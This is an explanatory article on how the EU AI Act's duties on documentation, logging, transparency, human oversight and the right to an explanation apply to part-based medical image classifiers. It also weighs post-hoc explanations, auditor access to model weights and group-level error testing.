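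Systems already on the market by these dates, and new copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage repairs, because a developer who disables half of a classifier's prototypes to remove a shortcut might have to meet all the duties at once if the edit counts as a significant change.

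### Four duties and one right

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries designate to assess products.

| Article | What it requires | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation, written before the system goes on the market and kept up to date | Authorities and notified bodies |
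| 12 | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | Those who monitor the system or investigate a fault |
| 13 | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known limits | Deployers |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and overrule it | The staff who oversee it |
| 86 | An explanation of an individual decision | The person affected |

Under Article 11, the documentation must contain the items listed in Annex IV, which include the system's general logic, the origin of the training data, the labelling procedure, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and signed and dated test reports. Small companies may use a simplified form. Article 11 gives patients and independent researchers no right to see the documentation.

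For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the logs to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the article lists only what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release. A medical classifier's logs therefore don't have to show which parts contributed to a score.

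Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must always state the expected accuracy, but must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider can sell an opaque model. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, presents explanation techniques as one way to help meet the article's requirements.

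Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. But a warning on the screen might make doctors aware of this bias without changing what they do, and the article sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

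### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 applies to decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A system isn't covered merely because it is a medical device, so a patient whose mole a classifier has labelled benign usually can't invoke the article.

Some medical systems may qualify because of how hospitals or authorities use them. Annex III covers emergency triage, which means deciding which patients need treatment first. It also covers some decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare. The European Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether a person is eligible for a preventive screening such as a mammogram. A system that identifies people who need preventive care but does not decide whether they are eligible is outside that category.

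Article 86 applies only when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This explains the hospital's decision and might not mention any prototypes. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

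The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes first. In February 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation under the GDPR. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is easy to calculate with a weighted sum of parts.

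It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, and Article 86 isn't one of them. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system is high-risk before December 2027.

### A fracture detector in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital uses a model like PIP-Net to detect broken hips on X-rays and decide which emergency patients to treat first. The model is a medical device and probably also a triage system, so all five articles could apply. The Omnibus sets no separate date for systems on both lists, so the provider would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

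| Article | What the part-based explanation could supply | What would have to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The model's general logic, with its prototypes and weights | Origin of the X-rays, accuracy by group, test reports |
| 12 | The score of each prototype, if the developers log it | Proof of which version ran |
| 13 | Help with interpreting a result | Expected accuracy and what might reduce it |
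| 14 | Evidence that a doctor can compare with the X-ray | Measurements of whether doctors catch the model's errors |
| 86 | The model's contribution to the decision | The hospital's other reasons for the order of treatment |

The explanations don't give error rates by group because each one covers only a single patient or the model's general rules. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients with broken hips, 900 of them older and 100 younger. The model misses 45 fractures in the older group (5%) and 20 in the younger one (20%), or 6.5% overall. A doctor could read a faithful explanation of every result without noticing this difference, because finding it requires counting the errors in each group.

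The prototypes may hint at where the data came from. In Nauta and colleagues' ankle X-rays, a prototype showing casts revealed that follow-up examinations had slipped into the collection. But a patch of bone doesn't show which hospital took the picture, how doctors confirmed the diagnosis or which patients are missing from the collection.

An explanation also can't prove that the model an auditor inspects is the one the hospital uses. The developer can calculate a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight in the model's file changes, and the hospital can log it with every result. The logged hash shows only which file the hospital claims to have used, so an auditor could check further by running some of the stored X-rays through the documented model and comparing the scores with those in the log. Annex IV requires the provider to document the system's version, but Article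 12 doesn't explicitly require a hash or, for a medical classifier, stored images.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

A developer debugging her own model wants to find its faults, whereas a hospital facing a complaint may want its decision to stand. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call situations like the hospital's adversarial and argue that most requests for explanations arise in them. They consider post-hoc methods unsuitable for these situations because the same decision can have many defensible explanations, and the party with an interest in the outcome gets to choose one.

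For example, suppose an ordinary network adds 6 points for "fracture" if an X-ray shows both a dark line in the bone and the special view that staff use for patients who can't stand. If either is missing, it adds nothing. The hospital's method explains the score by comparing the X-ray with a reference picture:

- If the reference has the special view but no dark line, the line gets all 6 points.
- If the reference has the line but an ordinary view, the view gets all 6 points.
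- If the reference has neither, SHAP gives 3 points to each.

All three calculations are correct. A hospital that wants to hide the model's reliance on the view can publish the first, and a patient who sees only that explanation can't show that it is misleading. A more accurate method wouldn't help, because the disagreement comes from the choice of reference picture.

A provider can also manipulate the model itself. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained networks to produce misleading heat maps with only a slight loss of accuracy.

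An explanation-based model would take away some of this freedom. If PIP-Net had one prototype for the dark line and another for the view, each would have a fixed weight, so the hospital couldn't move points from one to the other. But the provider would still choose which of several equally accurate models to sell, which training patches to display and what to call them. The provider could also show a prototype that seems to depict bone but responds to traces of the view.

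Bordt and colleagues' objection is much weaker when the auditor is a notified body that has the model's weights and some X-rays, because it can then test for most of these tricks. A patient given a printout of the matched patches is hardly better off than one given a heat map, because both have to trust the hospital.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than submit inputs and see outputs. They want auditors to have the model's weights and internal calculations, which allow stronger tests. They also want auditors to have documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, so that they can examine how the developer built the system and decide what to test. Because access affects what an audit can find, Casper and colleagues want auditors to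 report how much they had.

Companies may object that access to the weights would expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce these risks. For example, auditors could work on the company's premises or run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights.

The Act gives notified bodies some of this access. They receive the technical documentation, and under Annex VII they can demand more evidence or run their own tests. They can get the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The Omnibus applies these provisions to medical devices too.

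Part-based models are easiest to audit through their weights, so a rule that makes access to the weights a last resort suits them poorly. An auditor who could only submit X-rays would see only the prototypes that those X-rays activated. With the weights of Nauta and colleagues' model, she could list every prototype that counted towards "fracture", including those that appeared in only one view. The weights of an ordinary network would help her design tests but wouldn't give her such a list.

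### Testing results without explanations

Some audits have succeeded without access to the model's weights or any explanation of its decisions. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from face photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the companies had since reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

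This strongly supports London's view that careful testing matters more than understanding how a model works. Tests of a model's results measure the harm directly, work with any model and don't depend on a provider's choice of explanation. They also suit much of what Articles 11 and 13 require, such as accuracy for particular groups.

But such tests need enough people in every group. If the fracture detector misses 20% of fractures in younger patients, a test with only ten such fractures would show no misses about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). An emergency patient also can't learn from an error rate why she had to wait, and Article 86 is meant to give her that explanation.

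Testing a model's results can also miss a shortcut that nobody suspects. Reporting results separately for healthy and broken hips in each X-ray view could have exposed the shortcut in Nauta and colleagues' hip model, but the testers would first have needed a reason to divide the X-rays by view, and the prototypes provided one.

Error rates in well-chosen groups indicate better than any explanation whether a fracture detector is safe enough to sell. A part-based explanation can still help an auditor choose those groups, even if it is too unreliable to justify a decision to a patient.
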